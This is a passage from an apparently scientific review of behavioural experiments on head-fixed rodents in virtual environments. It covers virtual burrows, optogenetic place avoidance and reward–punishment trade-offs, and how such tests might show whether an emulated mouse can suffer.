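Fink, Axel and Schoonover (2019), in *A virtual burrow assay for head–fixed mice measures habituation, discrimination, exploration*, gave a mouse whose head was clamped in place somewhere to retreat. Despite its name, the virtual burrow is a real tube that slides almost without friction along the mouse's body. The mouse can't walk into the tube, but it can pull it up around itself with its legs. All the mice did this without training as soon as the researchers put them in the apparatus. When a motor pulled the tube back, they resisted, some with a force of more than three times their own weight. After a while they stopped resisting and stayed partly outside, and the researchers could then test what drove them back in.

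A strong puff of air on the snout made the mouse pull itself into the tube every time, after only about 18.5 milliseconds. Such speed suggests a reflex, but the mouse still pulled itself into the tube when Fink and colleagues aimed the puff at its hindquarters, even though this meant moving towards the air. When they replaced the tube with an open platform that slid in the same way but offered no shelter, the mice flinched but hardly moved it in either direction.

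The researchers then showed a growing black disc on a screen directly above the mouse. Mice retreated from it on most trials. They retreated from a small disc crossing the screen on only 13 percent of trials, and never from a shrinking disc. Each result comes from three mice with five trials each.

The three looming experiments differed in more than their displays:

| | Isaacson and colleagues | Pinke and colleagues | Fink and colleagues |
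|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Headset | Goggles covering the full visual field | Screen above the head |
| Experience | No earlier use of a head-fixed display | At least a week of running for water | No training |
| Showings | Repeated | One attack per session | Five |
| Main reaction | Startle | Freezing, often after running away | Retreat into the tube |
| How many reacted | Nearly all of 6–7 mice at the first showing | All 7 mice | 3 mice, on 73% of trials by the caption and 80% by the text |
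| Fading | Startle faded quickly, slowing down did not | Mice still froze on later days | None over five trials |

Fink and colleagues also used the burrow to test a learned fear. In a separate chamber, they exposed nine mice to one odour paired with foot shocks and another without shocks. The next day, back in the burrow and with no shocks, the mice retreated from the shock odour on 72 percent of trials and from the safe one on 26 percent. They typically took about 0.7 seconds to respond, much longer than they took to respond to an air puff. Unlike the Moculus experiment, this one included a session without punishment, but the mice were avoiding a smell rather than a place.

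Every mouse Fink and colleagues tested used the burrow's tube without training, so a pain test using the burrow would avoid the heavy dropout that preceded the tail shocks. However, the apparatus offers only one place to go, so it can show that a mouse wants shelter but not which of two places it prefers.

### When the display is at fault

Head-fixed mice reacted to the virtual cliff in a headset but not on monitors, which didn't make the cliff convincing. A researcher who had used only monitors might have concluded that the mice don't mind heights. When a mouse fails to react to a simulated threat, the reason may be a flaw in the simulation rather than anything about the mouse. This doubt would be harder to settle for an emulated mouse.

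It is less clear what makes a display good enough. Headsets show depth, cover more of the visual field and hide the laboratory, and the comparisons with monitors and projectors changed several of these things at once. Fink and colleagues' result suggests that a looming shape can work without a headset, because an ordinary screen worked when hung in the right place. Depth is more likely to matter for a cliff. Researchers could test this by showing both eyes the same picture through the headset, which would remove only the difference between the two views.

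The display seems to matter less when a mouse has time to learn. On the first day of training on Pinke and colleagues' track, mice with goggles did a much larger share of their licking just before the reward point than mice with monitors. After 4 to 6 days the two groups were about equal. Mice may learn to use a poor picture if it reliably predicts water, but a picture of a predator has to frighten them without training. A virtual corridor good enough to teach mice where a shock comes may therefore be useless for frightening them with a cliff.

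Before interpreting a missing response, an experimenter should show that the same animal, in the same rig, reacts to something that reliably alarms mice elsewhere. A looming disc is a good choice because it takes seconds and needs no training. If the mouse also ignores the disc, the experimenter has to check the display, the mouse's eyesight and its general condition before drawing conclusions about pain.

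### Alarm at an image

A looming disc does not touch or injure a mouse, so a mouse that flees from it is not in pain from it. The mouse is probably afraid, particularly if it stays frozen for several minutes, and fear is bad for the animal. *Neurovascular coupling in the basolateral amygdala modulates negative emotions* describes a similar experiment, in which a screeching virtual eagle dives at head-fixed mice while researchers record the mice's pupils and running speed.

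Some reactions may not indicate fear. In the virtual burrow, mice retreated from a harmless new odour on 67 percent of the first three trials but only 10 percent of later ones. When Fink and colleagues attached an odour source to the tube, so that the mouse had to come out to smell it better, the mouse did so. The retreat may have been caution about something unfamiliar, and the startle at a looming shape could be partly surprise.

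The air puffs in Moculus raise the same question. Numbing the snout during training would show whether the feel of the puff mattered or whether its sound was enough to make the mice run. To find out whether the puff hurt, the researchers would also need a painkiller that left the sense of touch intact.

In the virtual burrow, a mouse retreats in the same way from a looming disc and from an odour that was paired with foot shocks the day before. Neither hurts it at that moment. The retreat from the odour is better evidence about pain only because the experimenter knows about the shocks, and knows that the mouse retreated much less from an odour it had smelled in the same chamber without them.

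## Reward and punishment delivered directly to the brain

Air puffs and looming discs affect a mouse's brain through its skin and eyes. An emulated mouse might have neither, in which case the experimenter would have to write the punisher into the simulated nervous system as a pattern of activity. The closest precedent in live mice is optogenetic stimulation, usually with a laser that shines into the brain through a thin glass fibre. If a mouse avoids the place where the laser comes on, it does so without the punisher touching its paws, tail or snout.

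### The same mice in a box and on a wheel

Adam Gordon-Fennell and colleagues put the same mice through a place test twice, once free to walk about and once clamped by the head, in *An open-source platform for head-fixed operant and consummatory behavior*. They used laser light to stimulate cells in the lateral hypothalamus, where each mouse had a light-sensitive protein in only one of two groups of cells. One group releases GABA, which quiets other neurons, and earlier experiments had shown that mice will work to have these cells switched on. The other group releases glutamate, which excites other neurons, and mice avoid having these cells switched on. Control mice had the same surgery and laser light, but their neurons carried only a fluorescent marker and did not respond to the light.

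In the free version, the mouse walked around a box half a metre square with two identical compartments. A camera tracked the mouse, and the laser flashed whenever the middle of its body was in one particular compartment. The researchers ran one 20-minute session at each of six rates: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 pulses a second.

In the head-fixed version, the mouse could turn a Lego wheel, about 4 centimetres across, left or right with its front paws. The software treated one half of the wheel as the first chamber and the other as the second, so the mouse changed chambers by turning the wheel. For the first six sessions, nothing marked the two halves. For the next six, a 5-kilohertz tone played in one half and a 10-kilohertz tone in the other, and the mice's preferences became clearer. The tones probably helped, though the mice had also had six sessions of practice.

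The results were similar in both settings. As the pulse rate rose, mice with light-sensitive GABA cells spent more time in the stimulated half, and mice with light-sensitive glutamate cells spent less. The control mice showed no preference at any pulse rate. In both stimulated groups, the time a mouse spent with the laser on in the box correlated with the time it spent with the laser on at the wheel.

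Every session of the wheel test began in the half without stimulation, so a mouse that never moved would have been wrongly scored as a perfect avoider. But it would have got the same score at 0 pulses a second, and the avoidance grew with the pulse rate.

Gordon-Fennell and colleagues limited the test to real-time avoidance. They kept changing which half had the laser and which tone went with it, so that mice would not carry an association from one day to the next.

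### Why p = 0.085 does not mean "the same"

Gordon-Fennell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the box and the wheel. The p-value for the aversive group was 0.085, which means that if the two settings had the same average effect, about 8.5 percent of such experiments would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 percent. Missing the threshold does not show that there is no difference, especially with only eight mice.

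The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how much the experiment leaves open. The test statistic for the aversive group was *F* = 4.01. With only two settings to compare, its square root is about 2.00, which means that the average difference *D* was twice its standard error. For eight mice, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side:

*D* ± 2.36 × *D*/2.00 = −0.18*D* to 2.18*D*

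The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a true difference more than twice the observed one. If 11 mice had shown the same average difference and the same variation, the result would have been significant. The rewarding group had six mice and a p-value of 0.13.

To show that two tests are equivalent, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, perhaps one minute in a 20-minute session. They also need enough mice for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fit inside that limit. A strong correlation between box and wheel doesn't show equivalence, because the correlation would be perfect even if every mouse stayed exactly two minutes longer in the stimulated half of the wheel than in the stimulated half of the box.

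The experiment gives good support to the weaker claim that mice still avoid the stimulation when researchers clamp their heads and replace the chambers with two tones. The mice also avoided it more when it was stronger. Gordon-Fennell and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two tests, because the wheel lacks the spatial cues of a box. They think the mice almost certainly used different brain circuits for the two tests.

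### Working for a pause

The same mice could also earn stimulation, or relief from it, by poking their noses into a hole or turning the wheel.

| Task | Free to move | Head-fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Earn one second of rewarding stimulation | Nose poke; mice worked hard for it | Half a turn of the wheel; mice worked hard for it |
| Earn a three-second pause in aversive stimulation | Nose poke; mice responded less than controls | Half a turn of the wheel; mice learned to earn pauses |
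| Training sessions in the pause task | 3 | 11 |

Mice responded to rewarding stimulation similarly whether they were head-fixed or free to move. They learned within a session or so, worked harder for higher pulse rates, and quickly gave up when their actions no longer triggered the laser. Their responses to aversive stimulation differed between the two settings. Head-fixed mice learned to turn the wheel to pause the stimulation, but when free to move, the same mice made fewer nose pokes than control mice that felt nothing from the laser.

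Gordon-Fennell and colleagues suggest that a head-fixed mouse finds the right response more easily because it can do so little else. They also call the procedure "incapable of producing responding" in ordinary free-moving conditions, but the experiment can't show that, because the free mice had only three sessions of training and the head-fixed mice took seven to learn. The researchers also raised the head-fixed mice's stimulation from 5 to 10 pulses a second after the fifth session, so the weaker stimulation may not have been unpleasant enough for mice to work for relief from it.

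Still, the free mice poked less than the controls, and too little training would not explain that. Perhaps a mouse in an unpleasant state runs about or huddles in a corner, so it is less likely to discover that poking into a hole in the wall brings relief. The place test suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant in both settings. An emulated mouse with a simulated room to move in might likewise fail to find the switch that turns off its punishment, and an experimenter should not take that failure as a sign that it doesn't mind the punishment.

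The wheel task makes it easier to rule out agitation as the sole explanation, which may be why the mice ran in the Moculus experiment. The stimulation paused only when the mice turned the wheel in one direction. Stimulated mice turned it somewhat more than controls in the other direction, which could be agitation, but much more than controls in the direction that paused the stimulation.

### Avoidance after the laser is off

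Bowen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Topographic representation of current and future threats in the mouse nociceptive amygdala*, also tested for conditioned place avoidance, using neurons that are more likely to be involved in pain. The neurons lie in the central amygdala and respond when a mouse stands on a plate heated to 52 °C. The researchers stimulated either the front or the rear part of this population while mice walked freely in a box with two compartments.

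Both kinds of stimulation made mice avoid the compartment where the laser came on. A day later, with the laser off, the rear group still avoided it, while the front group avoided it less. So artificial stimulation can produce conditioned place avoidance, at least in real surroundings. The groups in this follow-up were very small, with four mice in the front group, five in the rear group and five controls.

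In another task, the mice could end the stimulation by crossing to the other side of the box. Both stimulated groups crossed sooner than controls and improved over three days of training. The front group moved more vigorously, even though it later showed the weaker memory. An experimenter who judged how bad the stimulation was by the vigor of the reaction would therefore have ranked the two groups in the opposite order from one who used next-day avoidance.

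Stimulating other neurons produces avoidance that does not last after the stimulation stops. In *Activation of basal forebrain-to-lateral habenula circuitry drives reflexive aversion and suppresses feeding*, Swanson, Ortiz-Guzman and colleagues (2022) stimulated a pathway into the lateral habenula, a small region that other experiments have linked to punishment and disappointment. Mice spent 28 percent of their time on the stimulated side of an arena, compared with 51 percent for controls. The researchers then marked one side with striped walls and paired it with stimulation for 20 minutes a day over three days. On the fourth day, with the laser off, the mice spent 51 percent of their time on the striped side.

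Swanson and colleagues call this aversion "reflex-like", but their experiments suggest another explanation for the missing memory. They let mice explore two identical objects, stimulated the pathway for 10 minutes, and a day later replaced one object with a new one. Mice normally spend more time with the new object. The stimulated mice divided their time equally, although the same mice preferred the new object when they had explored the identical objects without stimulation. The stimulation seems to have stopped them from forming memories, so they might have forgotten even a very bad experience.

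The researchers also found no rise in four stress hormones after stimulation, but the mice were probably already stressed, which weakens this evidence. Their average corticosterone before stimulation was about 380 to 440 nanograms per millilitre, roughly twice what Juczewski and colleagues measured in mice after a first session in the head clamp. Laboratories measure the hormone differently, but levels that high may have had little room to rise.

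The mice's behaviour around food also fits poorly with a simple reflex. In one experiment, fasted mice could eat ordinary or high-fat food, but entering either feeding area switched on the laser. Control mice visited the two areas about equally often, with 41 visits to the ordinary food and 45 to the fatty food. The stimulated mice made 27 and 56 visits, each lasting around two seconds, and ate about as much as the controls. A reflex could explain why they left quickly, but it would not by itself explain why they accepted the stimulation about twice as often for the fatty food.

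The habenula result suggests that a pain test in an emulation could give a false negative, because stimulation used as a punisher might be unpleasant while it lasts but disrupt the memory that conditioned avoidance depends on. To check for this, the experimenter could test whether the emulated mouse remembers something harmless that it learned just before the same stimulation.

### Writing a location into the hippocampus

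Experimenters can deliver the signal for a place directly to the brain, as well as a punishment. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained thirsty, head-fixed mice on a 2-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stay in a reward zone between 160 and 179 centimetres for three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than 10 times elsewhere, the trial ended and it faced a white screen for at least 10 seconds. The mice took about 17 training sessions to master the task.

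In each experiment the researchers first recorded the hippocampus for 15 minutes to find where each place cell fired. They then used a second laser to activate a chosen set of these cells as the mouse passed the 105-centimetre point. When they activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, the mice licked more at that point, half a metre too early. On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Licking tended to increase more when more of them responded.

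General excitation of the hippocampus doesn't explain the result. Activating a larger number of cells that had no place fields did not increase licking, and neither did activating cells that normally fired near the start of the track. Activating the start cells instead made mice overshoot the reward zone more often, as though they believed they had further to go. Robinson and colleagues infer that some mice judged their position partly by tracking their own movement, and that the stimulation set this estimate back to an earlier point. The scenery on the screen showed the mice where they were, but it did not fully correct the estimate.

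The mouse may have taken the stimulation to mean "water comes here" rather than "this is the 160-centimetre mark". Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two cells per session of the kind that follows the reward when it moves. Based on the share that Sosa and colleagues later found, the number would be two or three out of 15. Whichever way the mouse took the stimulation, it licked because it had learned to expect water, so the licking does not show that the stimulation was itself pleasant.

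In early trials, the mice slowed down while the laser was on. In later trials, they slowed before reaching the point where it came on. They had apparently learned to anticipate an artificial event at a virtual place, which is the kind of learning a place-avoidance test in an emulation would need. However, the mice were not punished there, and the anticipatory slowing did not persist once the laser was off.

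A pain test could go wrong in a similar way. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers reactivated hippocampal neurons that had been active while a mouse learned to fear a box, and the mouse's fear behaviour returned. If an input to an emulated brain reactivated a memory of danger, the emulated mouse might freeze or flee even though the input wasn't painful. Such inputs can also have side effects. After the reward-zone cells had been active at the wrong point for 10 minutes, many place cells changed where they fired, and the mice licked less in the true reward zone.

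### Noticing, disliking and hurting

An experimenter has to know that an animal dislikes an artificial input before calling it painful, because an animal can notice an input without disliking it. In *Optoception*, Luis-Islas, Luna and colleagues (2022) trained thirsty mice to go back and forth between two spouts for sugar water. On half of the trials, when the mouse was halfway across, a laser switched on some of its neurons as a signal to turn back. A mouse that turned back got another drink, and one that went on to lick the other spout got two puffs of air.

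Mice learned to use the signal whichever region the researchers stimulated, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. Some could detect a single pulse. Their performance fell to chance when the laser flashed outside the skull, so they were not simply seeing the light. Mice that had learned to respond to stimulation in one region performed at chance when the researchers first switched to the cerebellum, and had to learn again, which suggests that not all stimulation felt alike to them.

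Activating GABA cells in the prefrontal cortex or in one part of the thalamus appeared to be neutral, because mice would not press a lever to receive the stimulation and did not avoid a place where they received it. Yet it worked as well as rewarding stimulation did as a signal. Mice evidently don't avoid a place just because they can feel something odd happening in their brains there. The evidence that the stimulation wasn't rewarding is stronger than the evidence that it wasn't unpleasant, because in the place test the researchers paired it with the side each mouse already liked less, which made a further drop in preference harder to detect.

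Detectable but neutral stimulation would make a good comparison in a pain test if the animal is new to it. A mouse that has learned to associate a neutral signal with air puffs might avoid it because of the puffs. Luis-Islas and colleagues also leave open whether the mice consciously felt anything. They note that repeated pairing might have strengthened connections in the brain without conscious perception, and that the cerebellum, where stimulation also worked as a signal, is thought to contribute little to consciousness.

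An animal can dislike an input without being hurt by it. The hypothalamic glutamate cells might produce pain, since Phua and colleagues' experiment on hungry mice shows that pain signals reach the lateral hypothalamus. But the region also governs appetite, and Luis-Islas and colleagues made mice avoid a place by silencing the region's GABA cells, which mice like to have switched on. Silencing them also made thirsty mice drink less sugar water. These effects look more like a loss of pleasure or appetite than an injury.

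The evidence for pain is stronger in the amygdala. Bowen and colleagues found that stimulating the front neurons made mice jump on a plate not normally hot enough to make them jump, and that silencing them reduced jumping on a hotter one. Stimulating either part made mice flick their tails out of hot water sooner. But the rear neurons, which left the stronger memory of the place, also responded to a bacterial substance that makes mice feel ill, and silencing them weakened the loss of appetite it causes. A mouse might avoid the compartment because it had felt sick or alarmed there.

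A painkiller can help show whether an animal avoids an ordinary punisher because it hurts, but it is less useful when the laser acts directly on the brain. Numbing the paw or blocking pain signals in the spinal cord would have no effect, because the stimulation bypasses both. If morphine reduced the avoidance, it might do so by making the mouse feel better in general. The experimenter would need to know where in the brain the drug acts, and whether it also reduces avoidance of stimulation that is unpleasant but not painful.

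### What the living brain contributes

Activating particular neurons in the brain can make a mouse avoid a place without injured tissue, a sense organ or any signal from the body. The control mice had the same fibres in their brains and received the same light but did not avoid it, so the surgery and the light alone were not enough to cause avoidance.

What those neurons were connected to also mattered. The same pulses of blue light attracted a mouse when they activated GABA cells in the lateral hypothalamus and repelled it when they activated glutamate cells in the same region. Whether the resulting state was good or bad for the mouse depended on how the rest of its brain responded, and all these experiments used living brains.

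In an emulation, the circuits that respond to the input would be software too. An experimenter could raise the activity of simulated amygdala neurons to match a recording from a mouse in pain, and the emulated mouse might then leave the room and stay away the next day. The laser experiments make that behaviour plausible if the emulation copies the relevant circuits well enough. They give no direct evidence that the state causing the behaviour would be bad for the emulated mouse, because the part of the animal that made the stimulation bad was still biological in all of them.

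## Trading reward against cost in head-fixed animals

A mouse that avoids a place probably dislikes something there, but the avoidance is weak evidence of how strong the dislike is. A trade-off test can show its strength if the experimenter can separately vary the strength of the punisher, the reward and the animal's need, and if the animal's choices shift with all three.

Phua and colleagues varied the shock but not the animals' hunger in their test with food on an electrified grid. Researchers working with head-fixed animals have varied costs, rewards and needs, but mostly in separate experiments and rarely with painful stimuli.

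### Turning a wheel for sugar water

The most thorough work on effort and need is Gordon-Fennell and colleagues' *An open-source platform for head-fixed operant and consummatory behavior*, the paper with the wheel-based place test. They trained 31 thirsty, head-fixed mice to turn the wheel in one direction for sugar water. When the requirement for a reward rose from half a turn to a full turn, the mice turned the wheel more in the rewarded direction and no more in the other, so they had not just become restless. However, the full-turn requirement always came second, so some of the increase may have come from practice.

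In another task, each reward required more turning than the one before, and the researchers recorded the break point, which is the most turning a mouse will do for a reward before giving up. Rewards were 1, 5 or 10 squirts of about 1.5 microlitres each, and the mice had higher break points for larger rewards. The effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047 with one schedule for increasing the required turning and 0.040 with another), even though the largest reward was ten times the smallest. Larger rewards also quench thirst sooner, which would make a mouse give up earlier and hide part of the effect.

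The researchers compared some of this behaviour with a free-moving version of the task in the same mice. In both versions the mice worked harder when each drink required more work, and slowed down in a similar way after the first 10 minutes, but they earned more liquid when they could move freely. Clamping the head may therefore change the amounts in a trade-off but not its direction. A pain researcher could not assume that a mouse head-fixed on a treadmill would accept the same electric current for a drink as it does when moving freely in a box.

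### Sweet, bitter and salty drinks

Gordon-Fennell and colleagues made the drink itself unpleasant, which is closer to a real punisher than the effort of turning a wheel. Five spouts, each with a different concentration of the same substance, swung in front of the mouse in an unpredictable order, and the mouse had three seconds to lick each time. Thirsty mice licked less when the solution contained more quinine, which is bitter, or more salt. With quinine, they stopped drinking altogether around the fortieth of the 100 trials, even when the solution was weak. The researchers suspect that the bitter taste lingered and built up. The effects of repeated shocks might build up in the same way, and the last trials of a session would then measure something different from the first.

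Thirst and hunger changed these preferences. Nine mice tasted a range of sugar concentrations while short of water, then while short of food, and finally with as much of both as they wanted. Thirsty mice licked the most overall but cared little how sweet the drink was, presumably because they mainly wanted the water. Hungry mice licked far more for strong sugar water than for weak, and for the strongest they licked about as much as thirsty mice did. Every mouse went through the three states in the same order, so experience may have contributed to the differences. Earlier experiments with freely moving rodents found much the same pattern.

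The salt experiment comes closest to a full trade-off. The researchers gave seven mice a drug that makes the body lose salt, followed by food with almost no salt in it, and tested the same mice at another time with normal food, in an order that varied between mice. When short of salt, the mice drank more of a 0.25-molar salt solution, and also more plain water, perhaps because losing salt had made them thirsty. The unpleasantness of the drink and the need for salt both varied in the same animals, and licking depended on both. But the salt was both reward and punisher, so a mouse short of salt may accept a salty drink because it needs the salt or because the drink no longer tastes bad, and licking alone can't show which. The effects of a shock and a drink of water would be easier to separate.

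### Twelve drops or two in a virtual arena

None of those mice saw a virtual scene. Hwang, Jin and Lee (2024), in *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus*, tested whether rats would choose between virtual places based on how much reward each one gave. Eight hungry rats wore jackets that held their bodies on top of a large ball but left their heads free. Each trial began in the middle of a round virtual arena 1.6 metres across, surrounded by houses, rocks, mountains and trees. Two unmarked zones on opposite sides of the arena gave honey water, 12 drops in one and 2 in the other. The rat started facing one of six directions, so it could not find the better zone by always running straight ahead.

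After an average of 13 days of training, the rats went to the richer zone on more than three quarters of trials for two days in a row. They had learned to turn the scene until the correct part was in front of them and then run straight there.

Hwang and colleagues then silenced parts of the hippocampus with a drug. With the dorsal part silenced, the rats still headed for the richer zone but steered less accurately and often bumped into the arena wall near it. With the intermediate part silenced, they set off in scattered directions and ended up at the poorer zone more often than after an injection of salt water. They ran as fast as before, and the five rats also tested on a simpler task could still run to a flickering ball, so they could still move and still wanted the honey water.

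Hwang and colleagues conclude that the intermediate part links places with their value. The evidence that the two parts differ is weaker for the rats' choices (*p* = 0.1 when compared directly) than for the direction in which they set off (*p* < 0.05). The rats may also have forgotten where the richer zone was, rather than how much reward it gave. Either kind of forgetting would spoil a trade-off test, because an emulated rat with a poor copy of this region might enter a painful zone as often as a safe one, however much the pain bothered it.

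The experiment shows that rats prefer a larger reward at one virtual place to a smaller reward at another, and a trade-off test depends on this preference. It did not test a trade-off, however, because both zones were equally far from the start and a rat gave up nothing by choosing the larger reward.

### How long to stay at a virtual water source

Patch-foraging tasks make an animal trade reward against time. The animal collects food or water from a source that is running out, and has to decide when to leave for a fresh one. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions*, built such a task for head-fixed mice in a virtual corridor. When a signal appeared on the walls, the mouse could enter a patch by stopping, and it immediately got a drop of water. Each second after that, it had a chance of getting another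 drop. Drops were 1, 2 or 4 microlitres depending on the patch, and the chance started at 12.5, 25 or 50 percent and then decayed. The mouse could leave at any time by running again.

Mice stayed longer in patches with larger or more frequent drops. Ecologists have a rule for the best time to leave, the marginal value theorem. It says that an animal should go once the patch pays no more per second than the environment pays on average, travel included. If *s* is the drop size, *p* the starting chance and *r* the average rate, the decay in this task gives

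*s* × *p* × e^(−*t*/8) = *r*, so *t* = 8 ln(*sp*/*r*) seconds

Doubling the drop size should therefore add 8 ln 2, or about 5.5 seconds, whether the drop goes from 1 to 2 microlitres or from 2 to 4. But for the mice, going from 2 to 4 microlitres added more time than going from 1 to 2. They also left rich patches earlier than the ideal and poor ones later. Bukwich and colleagues explain the behaviour better with a running tally that rises with time, falls with each reward and makes the mouse leave when it reaches a threshold.

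A pain test can work with mice that forage imperfectly, as long as their choices shift in an orderly way. Their changing patience is a bigger problem. Some mice waited much longer than others, and the same mouse waited longer on some days and at some times within a session. An experimenter who gave shocks on Monday and none on Tuesday could easily mistake a change in patience for an effect of pain. Mixing punished and unpunished patches within each session would avoid this.

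Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, also varied the distance between patches, and compared a virtual task with a real one. Eight mice ran freely along real tracks of 1 or 4 metres with a sugar-water port at each end. Three other mice, which were head-fixed, ran 60, 100 or 200 centimetres on a treadmill through a virtual world made only of sound, in which a hiss grew louder as they approached the next patch. Both groups should have stayed longer at a patch when its reward ran out more slowly and when the next patch was further away.

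| Correlation with time spent in a patch | Freely moving | Head-fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Slower depletion, regular rewards | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Slower depletion, irregular rewards | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Longer distance, regular rewards | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Longer distance, irregular rewards | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Of these, only the 0.01 could easily be chance. It isn't clear why virtual distance mattered in one condition and not the other. The longest virtual run took about 30 seconds on average and the shortest about 13, so longer distances did take the mice more time. With three animals, one unusual mouse could have a large effect on the results. Webb and colleagues had fitted eight mice with head plates, but they excluded animals and sessions with poor performance, and visits in which the mouse spent too little of its time licking.

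The reward in a foraging task can be partly artificial too. In *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) had mice forage for water in rich and poor environments. The mice spent more time in patches in the rich environment. Stimulating the dopamine system to imitate a reward reproduced this bias, so an artificial signal in the brain can affect how long a mouse stays in a patch.

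### Water with a risk of an air puff

Several experiments have set a reward against something unpleasant. In Bloem, Huda and colleagues (2022), *Multiplexed action-outcome representation by striatal striosome-matrix compartments*, 13 head-fixed mice turned a wheel left or right. Each direction had separate odds of bringing water and of bringing a puff of air to the face, and the two sets of odds changed independently and without warning. The mice did hundreds of trials a session and adjusted their choices to both sets of odds. A reward without a puff still influenced their choices five trials later, while a puff without a reward had a detectable influence only on the next trial. This difference may simply be because the puffs were mild compared with the mice's thirst.

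Bloem and colleagues also recorded 5,831 neurons in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards and punishments. If these neurons had tracked the overall value of an action, those that responded to water should have tended to respond to the absence of a puff. Instead, about as many neurons responded to both water and a puff, or to the absence of both, as fit this pattern. This part of the striatum seems to represent good and bad outcomes separately, so an experimenter who looks there in an emulation for a single value combining them might not find one.

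In *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, head-fixed mice pulled a lever for water. One tone signaled a 90 percent risk of an air puff and another a 10 percent risk, and the water came either way. The mice pulled less when a puff was likely, and the paper concludes that the prefrontal cortex reduces pulling by making them less sensitive to reward. A drop in pulling may therefore mean that the water mattered less to the mice, rather than that the puff felt worse.

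Neither task had virtual surroundings, and both varied the chance of an air puff but not its strength. In Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, mice looked for water while a "monster" object threatened them. This is closer to a natural conflict but involves no pain. The air-puff zones in Judák and colleagues' headset were virtual, but the mice gained nothing by staying in them.

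| Task | Cost varied | Reward varied | Need varied | Virtual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel turning, Gordon-Fennell and colleagues | Turns per reward | Amount of sugar water | No | No |
| Licking, Gordon-Fennell and colleagues | Quinine or salt | Sugar | Thirst, hunger, lack of salt | No |
| Two zones, Hwang and colleagues | None | 2 or 12 drops | No | Yes |
| Patches, Bukwich and colleagues | None | Drop size and frequency | No | Yes |
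| Patches, Webb and colleagues | Distance | Speed of depletion | No | Yes, in sound |
| Wheel choice, Bloem and colleagues | Odds of a puff | Odds of water | No | No |

No published experiment appears to have set a graded painful stimulus against a reward in a virtual world, but the methods for one exist. Bukwich and colleagues' mice decide how long to stay in patches of nine different values, and the tail-coat from the fear experiments can deliver shocks of different strengths. If some patches came with a mild shock every few seconds, the experimenter could measure how much extra water would keep a mouse there as long as in a patch without shocks. To complete the test, the experimenter would repeat this with mice at two levels of thirst.

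### When the experimenter sets the thirst

Mice in a virtual-reality rig usually run because they are thirsty, so lowering their thirst is awkward. A mouse that has drunk plenty may ignore a patch with shocks only because it ignores all patches. The experimenter would need to check that it still stops at safe patches.

Thirst is also hard to set precisely in a live animal. Gordon-Fennell and colleagues restricted water to bring mice down to 80–90 percent of their normal weight, but several drank enough during the sessions to stay above 90 percent. A mouse's weight, or how much it had drunk the day before, hardly predicted how much it licked. The researchers could withhold water, but they could not set how much a given lack of water mattered to the mouse compared with a bitter taste.

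In an emulation they might. Suppose a programmer represents thirst by a number *T*, values a drink of *V* microlitres at *T* × *V*, and gives a shock of *I* milliamps a badness of *b* × *I*. The emulated mouse accepts the shock whenever the drink is worth more. It is indifferent when the two are equal, at a current of

*I* = *TV*/*b*

For a drink of 4 microlitres, this gives:

| Thirst setting *T* | Badness per milliamp *b* | Indifference point |
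|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 0.05 mA |
| 10 | 400 | 0.10 mA |
| 5 | 200 | 0.10 mA |

Doubling the thirst setting doubles the current the mouse will accept, although the shock is as bad as before. Halving the badness has the same effect. An experimenter who saw only the choices couldn't tell the second row from the third, even by trying other drink sizes, because the choices depend only on the ratio of *T* to *b*. This mouse would also meet every requirement of a trade-off test, because the programmer wrote a formula that makes its choices shift with the shock, the drink and the thirst.

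In a good emulation, the copied circuits would weigh thirst against the shocks without such a formula. The experimenter would feed a thirst signal into copies of the neurons that respond to a lack of water, and would have to choose only the signal's strength. A convenient choice could still make the emulated mouse look brave or timid. To set the strength fairly, the experimenter could adjust it, before using any shocks, until the emulated mouse drank as much and worked as hard for a drink as live mice do after a day without water. The experimenter would then keep the strength fixed and introduce the shocks. If the emulated mouse turned down drinks at about the same currents as live mice, it would be making a trade-off that nobody had programmed.

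Live mice become less thirsty as they drink during a session, so a drop of water is worth less to them at the end than at the beginning. An experimenter could avoid this with an emulated mouse by holding its thirst constant throughout the test, so that all its choices would be comparable. But if thirst feels bad to the emulated mouse, it would go on feeling bad however much the mouse drank.

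## Simulated brains in simulated bodies

Setting an emulated mouse's thirst is still a thought experiment. But researchers and hobbyists have connected simulated brains to simulated bodies, mostly those of flies, and in December 2026 a startup announced a software model of one particular mouse. Some of these virtual animals behave convincingly, but showing that they do so for the same reasons as a real animal is much harder.

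### Checking a copy against the original

Researchers can map more of a brain than they can record. To map its wiring, they remove the brain, slice it and image the slices with an electron microscope. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images show which neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong each connection is. Recordings made while the same animal was alive could supply some of the missing information, but data sets that include both the recordings and the wiring map are extremely rare. Nobody has yet recorded over 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out single spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send.

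Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as noradrenaline that adjust whole circuits. An emulated rat without noradrenaline might have normal reflexes but do badly in a place-avoidance test for pain, like the rats whose noradrenaline neurons Iqbal and colleagues destroyed.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest checking a brain model against recordings that its builders did not use to fit it. They also suggest putting the model in a simulated or robotic body to compare its movements with the original animal's, and testing how it responds when researchers interfere with it in a controlled way. The field has no agreed standards for any of these tests.

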